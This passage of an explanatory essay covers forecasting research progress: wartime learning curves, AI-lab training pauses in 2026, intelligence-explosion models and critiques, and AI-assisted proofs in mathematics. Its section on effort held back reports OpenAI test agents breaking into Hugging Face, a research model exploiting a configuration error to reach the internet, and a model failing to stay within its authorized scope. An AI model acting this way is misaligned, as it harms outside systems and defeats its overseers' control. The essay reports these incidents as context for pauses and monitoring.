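| Contract prices by branch of the armed forces | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

In the first row, experience grew by about 20% a month. Multiplying this by a $\beta$ of −0.217 gives a fall of 4.4% a month, and time accounts for the other 2.2%. Overall, Lafond and colleagues conclude that demand and time mattered about equally.

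One of Ford's armored cars illustrates that experience matters more than the rate of output. Production peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labor needed for each vehicle kept falling. By contrast, an earlier study of a Boeing bomber plant found that productivity stopped growing once output was cut. Lafond and colleagues did not find the Boeing pattern across their wider data.

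The result is weaker for contract prices. When Lafond and colleagues allowed each branch its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original figure. Products also differed widely. Prices for the Quartermaster Corps, which bought everyday goods such as clothing, rose during the war.

The share of the fall in costs that followed time includes anything that lowered costs independently of a product's own output. Some of it may come from deliberate effort such as research, because federal research spending grew very fast during the war and Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures for it by product. Most of the products also had nearly fixed designs, so the study covers making known things more cheaply and can't show whether demand produces breakthroughs.

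The result suggests a forecast between those of Moore's law and Wright's law. For example, a technology's cost might fall by 0.10 a year on a natural-log scale, with experience accounting for half of the fall. If a government doubles the growth rate of cumulative production, the yearly fall becomes 0.15, and after ten years the cost is 22% of its starting value. Moore's law, which depends only on time, would give 37%, and Wright's law, which attributes the whole fall to experience, would give 14%.

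### Effort held back in 2026

Companies can also reduce their effort or direct it elsewhere. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It also expanded its monitoring of the agents, estimating that this would use about 20% as much computing power as the monitored work.

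In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again suspended training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

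The same month, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies across the industry should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes the checkpoints he suggested instead of an open-ended halt. A model that reached a certain level of ability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance.

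On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for part of the delay. Hours after the announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

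Pauses of this length would barely show on a trend. Reasoning models have been gaining about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, which amounts to 1.6 points in six weeks and about 0.4 in 11 days. The index also went nearly three months without a new record in the summer of 2026, so either pause could look like an ordinary gap between releases. The record can also keep rising while one company waits, because it tracks whichever company is ahead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's announcement.

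A rule that applied to every new model would have a larger effect, because it would change the trend's slope. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic now bars a newly trained frontier model from helping to develop later ones for 14 days, except in safety work, and that Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. If each new generation takes six months and the wait adds its full length to that, a 14-day wait would slow progress by 7%, and a 60- to 90-day wait by 25–33%. The real effect should be smaller, since people and older models can keep working during the wait.

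### When to model effort

A forecaster can usually leave effort out if it has been growing steadily and nothing suggests that this will change. Including it would mean forecasting two quantities instead of one, with little gain in accuracy. Effort belongs in the forecast when it can't keep growing at its old rate, or when a government or company has announced a large change. The forecaster can then give a separate date for each level of effort, as the fusion planners did, along with the odds of each level.

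This works only if there is some evidence of what extra effort achieves. The wartime estimates provide it for mass production, and the history of chip research provides it for transistor density. The evidence is much weaker for a project that has never been done, even if the science is well understood. In 1944 the Manhattan Project's scientists learned that plutonium from their reactors would not work in the simple bomb design they had planned, and they had to develop a much more difficult one within about a year. They succeeded, but a forecaster could not have predicted that from any earlier record.

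When a necessary discovery is missing, more money makes finding it more likely, but forecasters still can't predict when it will happen. In 1937, a forecaster could not have estimated how long an atomic bomb would take, whatever the budget. Two years later, after fission was discovered, a forecast based on effort was at least possible. Bohr's remark about turning a country into a factory was a rough forecast of this kind.

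Anthropic's delay involves both kinds of work. UA.News reports that the company has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, and it can estimate how long the next thousand will take. Nobody has a comparable count for alignment, the work of making a model reliably pursue what its developers intend. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that careful operations and moderate caution can make the risks acceptably small. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

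## How smarter-than-human intelligence could change the rate of discovery

Humans did nearly all the research behind past trends. They gained colleagues, money and better tools, but their brains hardly changed. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) considered a machine that far surpassed humans at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than any human engineer. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

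His argument gives a reason to think the machine could build something better than itself, but it doesn't show how much better. If each generation improves on the last by a smaller amount, the process can stall close to where it began. The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Much of the later debate is about whether this thesis is even roughly true.

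*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) compares smarter-than-human intelligence to the evolution of human thought. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can try out plans in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected minds that could run such simulations at much higher speeds to outpace human research in the same way. He estimated when they would arrive by extending the trend in computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought trends would become useless only after that point, so his method is consistent, but the hardware trend is evidence only for his date, not for what happens afterward.

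### More minds, faster minds and better minds

A smarter-than-human AI could change research by adding more, faster or better minds. These changes have different effects, and human history provides much more evidence about some than others.

**More minds.** A company that has built one AI researcher can run as many copies as its computers allow. History is most useful for judging the effect of adding researchers, because the number of human researchers has grown enormously. Extra researchers help, but they partly duplicate each other's work. In the chance model of multiple discovery, doubling the average number of discoverers per possible discovery from one to two raises the share that somebody makes from 63% to 86%. Copies of one AI might duplicate each other's work more than people do, because they would tend to have the same ideas, or less, because they could share their results instantly.

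More minds could raise the rate of economic growth even if none were smarter than a person. Hanson modeled an economy with emulations, which are software copies of scanned human brains. At present, adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains. If a computer running an emulation can do a worker's job, this limit disappears, and the economy can grow about as fast as it can build computers. Hanson's equations gave a doubling time on the order of months.

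**Faster minds.** Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a human one that runs much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in 32 seconds. Speed helps with problems that can't be split among more people. If a proof needs twenty steps in sequence, and each takes a month of thought, a hundred mathematicians may finish no sooner than one. A mind a hundred times faster would finish in six days, but it would experience a week-long experiment as almost two years of waiting. No one has observed such a mind, so evidence about the effects of speed has to come from faster tools, which speed up only some of the work.

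Vinge doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. A mind as far above ours as ours is above a dog's might have ideas that no number of people would reach at any speed. The human record offers only hints about this. Olympiad scores show that talent matters even among very able people, but not what happens beyond the top of the human range.

People disagree about how wide the range of human intelligence is. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Alexander, 2017) describes Yudkowsky's view that the gap between an average person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. If so, an AI that took decades to reach average human ability might pass Einstein almost immediately afterward. But Grace found that chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating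 the best.

Grace suggested that human abilities vary widely because of harmful mutations. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine is easy to improve. This is a good reason not to estimate how hard it would be to build something smarter than a genius from the gap between ordinary people and geniuses. The chess record is still a useful warning against assuming that AI will always pass quickly through the human range, though a program built to play chess is a poor model for one that does research.

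### An equation for new ideas

Economists describe research with an idea production function, which gives the rate of new ideas from research input and the existing stock of ideas. A standard version is

$$g_A=\frac{\dot A}{A}=\delta S^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}.$$

Here $A$ is the stock of ideas, $\dot A$ is the amount added each year, and $g_A$ is the growth rate. $S$ is research input and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra research helps. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling research doubles the growth rate, and if it is 0.5, doubling research raises the growth rate by only 41%. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 1, each doubling of $A$ halves the growth rate if research input stays the same.

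Taking logarithms gives

$$\log g_A=\log\delta+\lambda\log S-\beta\log A.$$

When growth is steady, the left side doesn't change from year to year, so the changes on the right must cancel out. If $g_S$ is the growth rate of research input, then $\lambda g_S=\beta g_A$, and

$$g_A=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_S.$$

Steady progress therefore requires steadily growing research, as it did for Moore's law. The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is the number of doublings of $A$ that come from each doubling of research. For transistor density, the ratio was about 5, because density grew 35% a year while research grew about 7%. For the productivity of the US economy as a whole, estimates by Bloom and colleagues imply a ratio of about a third.

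Now suppose AI does the research. If $A$ is the efficiency of AI software, doubling it lets the same computers run about twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. Research input is then proportional to $A$, or $S=cA$, and substituting this into the equation gives

$$g_A=\delta c^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

If $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, the growth rate rises with $A$, so progress accelerates without further outside help. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If $\lambda$ is smaller, the growth rate falls even though AI is doing all the research. Hanson asked John Clark for this analysis in 1998, but it still lacks numerical values.

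Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. The table shows how long ten doublings, which increase $A$ about a thousandfold, would take if $\lambda$ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months.

| $\beta$ | $\lambda/\beta$ | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 months | 3.7 years |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 6 months | 5 years |
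| 0.75 | 0.8 | 15 months | 8.3 years |

In the top row, the formula reaches infinity after about seven and a half years, though physical limits would stop real software long before that. Growth in the years before then doesn't look very explosive. Whether the ratio is above or below 1 matters in the long run, but a ratio of 1.2 would bring the thousandfold gain only about 15 months sooner than a ratio of 1. The initial speed can matter just as much. If automating research made the first doubling take one month instead of six, all ten doublings would take less than a year and a half, even with a ratio of 0.8.

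### Estimates for software

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought researchers Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded that this ratio was more likely than not to be above 1 for AI software. Davidson and Tom Houlden later used a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They gave about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

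A range from 0.4 to 3.6 includes both rapid acceleration and a quick slowdown. The Effective Altruism Forum post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes the evidence for increasing returns as suggestive but very uncertain, because the data are weak and the models leave out important things, and it proposes targeted experiments. A commenter replied that it would be better to study the actual tasks AI would have to take over, and whether AI is getting better at learning from few examples or continuing to learn on the job.

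*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* doesn't assume that AI already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues start from the rough historical trend that research effort at AI companies and the efficiency of AI algorithms have each about tripled every year. At that rate, tripling effort triples efficiency, which adds about 7 points to Epoch AI's capabilities index. For self-improvement to sustain itself, those 7 points must be enough to triple research effort again, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15%.

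Cunningham and colleagues estimate from developers' reports of how much AI helps them that each point recently increased research effort by about 9%. At that rate, seven points would not quite double research effort, so the loop would not yet sustain itself. They think the percentage has been rising and don't rule out that it will reach the threshold soon.

The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table changes only the paper's assumption about this rate, using estimates the paper collects from other studies.

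| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Research productivity needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Initial training of the largest models | 18% |
| 3 times | Initial training | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would be above the threshold. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, because companies have begun using far more AI labor. If so, each tripling of effort contributes less and the threshold is higher. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's contributors call the calibration "very loose". They say the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

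A loop that can't sustain itself can still matter a great deal. If $k$ is its strength as a share of the threshold, Yudkowsky's 1998 method of adding up successive gains gives a total of

$$1+k+k^2+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-k}.$$

At 9% against a threshold of 15%, $k$ is about 0.6 and the total is 2.5. If $k$ stayed there, progress would not explode but would eventually settle at about two and a half times the rate that people and computing power would have produced without the loop.

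### What faster thinking can't hurry

These calculations treat research as if any input could replace any other. In practice, some steps take a fixed time however clever the researchers are, such as waiting for cells to grow or for volunteers in a vaccine trial to catch a disease. If a share $f$ of a project consists of such steps, and everything else becomes $s$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by

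$$\frac{1}{f+\dfrac{1-f}{s}}.$$

Suppose experiments that nobody can speed up take 30% of a project's time, and thinking takes the rest. Thinking 100 times faster would then speed up the whole project by a factor of $1/(0.30+0.007)$, or about 3.3. Thinking 1,000 times faster would barely improve on that, because even with infinitely fast thought, the experiments would still take 30% of the original time.

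Better minds might avoid some of those experiments. If they needed only a third as many, the fixed part would fall from 30% to 10%, and the overall gain would rise from 3.3-fold to 9.3-fold. Better judgment would then help far more than extra speed. In drug development, only about one in ten candidates that enter human trials is eventually approved. If researchers could raise that to one in two, they would need two trials per success on average instead of ten, even if each trial took as long as before. But a developer that could already afford to run all ten trials at once would mostly save money rather than time.

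Einstein's work shows how much a person can discover by thinking about existing data. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with general relativity, without a new observation. Yudkowsky took this idea to an extreme in his 2008 essay *That Alien Message*, where he wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

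Thinking of a hypothesis is much easier than establishing that it is true. For an apple falling on Earth, Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by roughly one part in a billion, so a webcam could not show which was right. Smarter minds can learn more from the data they have and choose more informative experiments, but when two theories predict the same result for every observation so far, somebody still has to make a new observation to tell which is right.

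In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei used the economic idea of marginal returns to ask how much extra intelligence helps when other things are scarce. The limits he listed include the speed of the outside world, missing data, problems too complex to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He nonetheless expected powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

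By the formula above, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if less than 10% of the original work can't be sped up or avoided. Amodei's tenfold speed-up therefore depends on AI getting around many of today's limits, which he expected it to do over time by inventing better experimental methods. He noted that a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, account for much of the progress in biology. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes generally. The delay suggests that many discoveries in biology are already possible but nobody has thought of them yet, though a few famous cases can't show how many.

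AI research is also limited by computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Suppose useful research depends equally on researchers and experiments, so that doubling the researchers alone raises it by 41%. If the computing power for experiments stayed fixed, a ratio of 1.2 would then fall to 0.6, and the explosion would die out. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for experiments, but their results were inconclusive. More efficient algorithms would let the same computers run more experiments, which would ease the bottleneck unless experiments have to grow along with the best models.

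Progress can also stall because AI improves only some parts of its own development. If two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Some parts can improve only so much. Software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that such limits will produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI can help with the next bottleneck.

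Companies earn more revenue from more capable AI and can spend it on chips and data, which might relieve some bottlenecks. But data centers take time to build, so this feedback loop is slower than one that works only through software.

### Chain reactions and their delays

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) used the first nuclear reactor to show why the strength of a feedback loop matters. The reaction depended on $k$, the average number of further neutrons each neutron led to. A reaction levels off if $k$ is below 1 and grows on its own if $k$ is above 1. When Enrico Fermi's team started the reactor in 1942, $k$ was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes.

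The growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. Without the delay, the same $k$ would have doubled the neutron level every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this from physics. If he had instead piled up uranium and assumed the neutron curve would continue as before, he could have caused a disaster. Yudkowsky said he wasn't arguing that minds behave like uranium, but the example is a fair warning that a smooth curve can show no sign of a threshold just ahead.

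AI development has delays too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole research system, including the time it takes to evaluate, train and deploy a new AI. The system's behavior depends on how much better AI helps further research, how quickly improvements get harder, and how long an improvement takes to feed back into research. Suppose each round of improvement is 1.2 times the size of the last. The pace of improvement then doubles in just under two years if a round takes six months, and in less than a month if a round takes a week. The mandatory waiting periods that Amodei proposed in 2026 would make each round longer without changing how much it gains.

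Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. In a "fizzle", improvements become exponentially harder to find. For example, if a system's gain is the natural logarithm of the work it puts in, 1,000 units of work yield about 6.908 units, and reinvesting those raises the gain only to about 6.915. In "combustion", AI gradually speeds up the world economy as AI's share of the economy grows. In an "explosion", an AI improves its software or acquires more computers so fast that it doesn't have to wait for new factories. Yudkowsky attributed roughly the "combustion" view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed this.

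Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence for an intelligence explosion. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* had taken to evolve from *Australopithecus*. He argued that the later step should have taken much longer if better brains had been getting exponentially harder to build, but admitted that this was very oversimplified. Another explanation is that human ancestors already had excellent vision, memory and social skills, and gained enormously from adding one missing ability, such as language. If so, the gain could happen only once, and it would be weak evidence about whether an AI that already has language could make a similar leap.

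### The debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about much of this in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Hanson wanted to reason from kinds of growth that economists had already studied. His test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the mouse and an early form of hypertext in the 1960s and used its own tools to build better ones. Hanson asked why this hadn't put Engelbart's team far ahead of everyone else, if improving the means of improvement could do that for a small team.

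Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Better tools helped his researchers with part of their work but left their brains unchanged, so each improvement led to a much smaller one. An AI could change the system that does its thinking. Both explanations fit the facts, because neither a $k$ of 0.1 nor a $k$ of 0.9 produces runaway growth. Engelbart's experience shows that a feedback loop isn't enough for an explosion, but not how strong an AI's loop would be.

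Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought that useful abilities depend on a vast amount of accumulated knowledge, and that projects would trade with and copy each other. Yudkowsky thought a few insights into the architecture of minds could give one system a large lead. So far, rivals have stayed close. DeepSeek, for example, released a reasoning model comparable to OpenAI's four months after OpenAI did. The short delay supports Hanson's view that projects would copy each other, but people were still doing most of the research. If progress became ten times faster, a four-month lead might mean a much larger gap in ability.

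Whether worldwide AI progress speeds up is a separate question from whether one company gets far ahead. Progress could speed up enormously with several companies advancing together, or one company could take a large lead while the overall trend hardly changes.

### The case against an explosion

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that a person's abilities come largely from language, books, tools and other people, so a better brain in an unchanged world would soon run into other limits. He also argued that science already improves itself, since scientists use earlier discoveries to make new ones, yet it advances at a roughly steady pace while using ever more people and money.

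Chollet is right that science has not sped up in proportion to the large increase in effort. In the equation, his evidence shows that $\beta$ is above zero. But if progress increases research input in proportion, an explosion requires only that $\lambda$ be greater than $\beta$. Past scientific progress didn't increase research input this way. A better microscope helps biologists, but it doesn't double the number of biologists. The argument about surroundings has a similar gap, because an AI could use the same books and tools as people, and build more, though it would still face the delays of using physical equipment.

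The philosopher David Thorstad made a more detailed case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that a claim as extraordinary as an intelligence explosion needs very strong evidence, and that bottlenecks, physical limits and the growing difficulty of finding good ideas all count against it. He also pointed out that huge increases in computing power often bring only modest gains in performance. In chess, each doubling of computing power adds a roughly constant number of rating points, so ratings rise only linearly as computing power grows exponentially.

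Whether such gains are modest depends on the scale. Under the Elo system, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 points means a hundred to one, so steady growth in ratings is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Chess ratings can't show whether points or odds are the better measure of intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem because the strength of the whole loop doesn't depend on the scale used for capabilities. If a new scale makes each point easier to gain, each point also adds less to research.

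Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is still reasonable. Estimates of the ratio run from 0.4 to 3.6, which is too wide a range to show that an explosion will happen or to rule one out.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, raised a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between improving AI methods, turning them into useful products, and getting those products widely adopted. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and reorganize work. Hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous will probably adopt AI slowly too. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

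This argument is strong for economic output but weaker for AI research, where companies can start using their own systems at once. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates the "narrow" abilities that improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that matter elsewhere. Progress in the narrow abilities could accelerate while medicine and manufacturing advance at close to their old pace. A forecaster who sees AI efficiency rise sharply shouldn't assume that drug approvals will rise sharply too.

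### Where extra genius would help

Even if AI greatly increases the supply of talent, discovery won't speed up equally everywhere. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models two kinds of knowledge worker. Routine workers apply existing knowledge, while geniuses create new knowledge, which gets harder the further it is from what people already know. In the model, when AI systems can also create knowledge, but less efficiently than human geniuses, the geniuses move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage is greatest. If AI becomes almost as efficient as human geniuses, it may replace routine workers completely.

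In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that helps optimize an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. They note that many observers think AI has so far picked only the low-hanging fruit.

The shape of the progress curve depends on how the range of problems AI can solve changes over time. If AI can quickly solve 40% of the open problems in a field but none of the rest, progress will jump while it works through them, then return to about the old rate. This changes the curve's level. If AI becomes able to solve more of the remaining problems each year, the slope changes. The two curves could look the same for the first few months. Adding more minds of the same quality would speed up work on the problems they are able to solve, but solving harder problems would require better minds.

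### Which curve to extend

Extending the past trend is reasonable while AI contributes a small or steady share of research. That trend already includes about a tripling of research effort each year, so progress can fall below it as well as rise above it. If AI companies could no longer afford that growth, progress would probably slow unless AI labor made up the difference.

Once AI does a large and growing share of the research, forecasters should forecast the research input and work out progress from it. If AI adds more minds, they need to estimate how many AI researchers the available computers can run, how much those researchers duplicate each other's work, and which experiments will hold them back. If AI provides faster minds, they need to divide the work into steps that speed up and steps that don't. Both methods use quantities that forecasters can measure or at least estimate within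 limits.

This method is least precise when the answer matters most. With a loop strength of 0.3, progress settles at 1.4 times the rate without the loop. At 0.6 it settles at 2.5 times, and at 0.9 at 10 times. Above 1, it doesn't settle while the conditions last. A forecaster whose best estimate is 0.6, but who could be wrong by 0.3 either way, can't tell whether to expect a mild speed-up or a tenfold one. Separate forecasts for each case, with rough odds, show this uncertainty better than a single curve through the middle.

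Neither curve helps much in forecasting discoveries by minds better than any human mind. A forecaster can still rule some things out, because such a mind could not shorten a trial that must last a year, or choose between two theories without data that distinguish them. But the human record contains no example of what such a mind would notice in the data people already have.

The most useful new data would come from AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues found no published figures for how much of these companies' research spending goes on running AI researchers. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. That trend can't be extrapolated far, because a share can't exceed 100%. If the share has already reached 2%, it can't grow 100-fold again, and further growth in AI labor will have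 to come mostly from more computers or more efficient software.

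## What AI systems have done to the pace of research so far

By the end of 2026, AI systems had helped produce mathematical results that would count as breakthroughs by almost any standard. It is much less clear whether research as a whole has sped up. A field can gain a few spectacular results while most of its work continues at the old rate, and engineers can write far more code without making discoveries any sooner. The evidence on breakthroughs is best in mathematics, where computers can check proofs. Most figures on the speed of AI research come from the companies that do it.

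### A proof about fluids

Some caution about these claims is reasonable because an early one was wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found published solutions that the person who maintains an online list of these problems had missed. The researchers involved admitted their mistake.

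Eleven months later OpenAI announced a much bigger result, and this time it published a proof. The result concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For a fluid that can't be squeezed into a smaller volume, they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=\nu\nabla^2u-\nabla p+f,\qquad \nabla\cdot u=0.$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity at each point, $p$ is its pressure divided by its density, $\nu$ measures how thick the fluid is, and $f$ is an outside force, such as stirring. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can have a "blowup", in which the speed given by the equations becomes infinite within a finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Until September 2026, mathematicians had solved only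 one of them, the Poincaré conjecture.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a blowup can happen in a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that Clay's statement of the problem allows such a force, so the proof would answer the prize question while leaving open what happens without one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls the proof by far the most important an AI model has found, if it holds up.

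On 1 September OpenAI heard a rumor that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and it set an unreleased model to work on all six that remained. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the effort grew from about 100 agents to as many as 10,000, which exchanged 2.7 million messages and worked for 88 hours, or at most about a hundred years of combined running time. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that, at OpenAI's public prices, the Navier–Stokes work would have cost about $6–10 million and the whole search $15–20 million.

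OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians generally accept the result because the code compiled. But a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the 166-page paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians who study the paper are learning from a proof that no computer has checked.

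On 20 November two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, posted a 79-page paper claiming a blowup with no outside force. They had used AI too. The paper depends on numerical data that they had not released by late November, so nobody outside the team could fully check it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. It concerns the zeta function, which for a complex number $s$ with real part above 1 is

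$$\zeta(s)=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n^s}.$$

Mathematicians extend the function to other values of $s$. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero has a real part of ½. The zeros limit how far the number of primes below $x$ can differ from the standard estimate. If no zero has a real part above $\theta$, the error is at most about $x^{\theta}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error for $x=10^{24}$ is at most around $10^{12}$.

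Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had claimed a proof that no zero has a real part above ⅞, which would allow an error of around $10^{21}$. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, this weaker statement is also true, even if OpenAI's proof contains a mistake.

Alpöge released no ordinary paper, only 17 million lines of Lean. Outsiders took about a day to certify them. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the process:

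1. They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

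The third step guards against code that proves something other than the Riemann hypothesis, and the fourth against a bug in Lean. The checkers follow fixed logical rules and share nothing with a language model like Claude, so one AI is not checking another's work. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, put his confidence in the proof at 98 or 99%. Clay had not decided by early December whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

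The only account of who did what is Alpöge's own. He started from a 1969 argument in which Sergei Stepanov proved an easier counterpart of the hypothesis. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge replaced this technique with a series of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the series had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and admitted that he wasn't yet an expert on the parts Claude had supplied.

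On this account, a gifted person still chose the direction, but the account can't show whether the proof depended on him in particular. Another mathematician with the same model might have chosen the same starting point a month later, or nobody might have for years.

### 722 manuscripts and the failures behind them

Famous problems are a small and unusual sample. To judge how much mathematics AI can do, a forecaster needs to know how often it succeeds, but companies have tended to publish its successes and not its failures.

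In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing problems. The company said each had cost less than $2,000 in computing. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had said there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade.

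On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the success rate is about 9%. At $2,000 an attempt, each success would cost about $21,500 including failures, still much less than a mathematician's yearly salary.

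However, the 9% depends on how OpenAI chose the problems and results. The company published only the results it considered significant. Some of the questions are so specialized that several mathematicians suspect the model generated them, rather than anyone at OpenAI. If so, the problems may be skewed toward ones the model can solve. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

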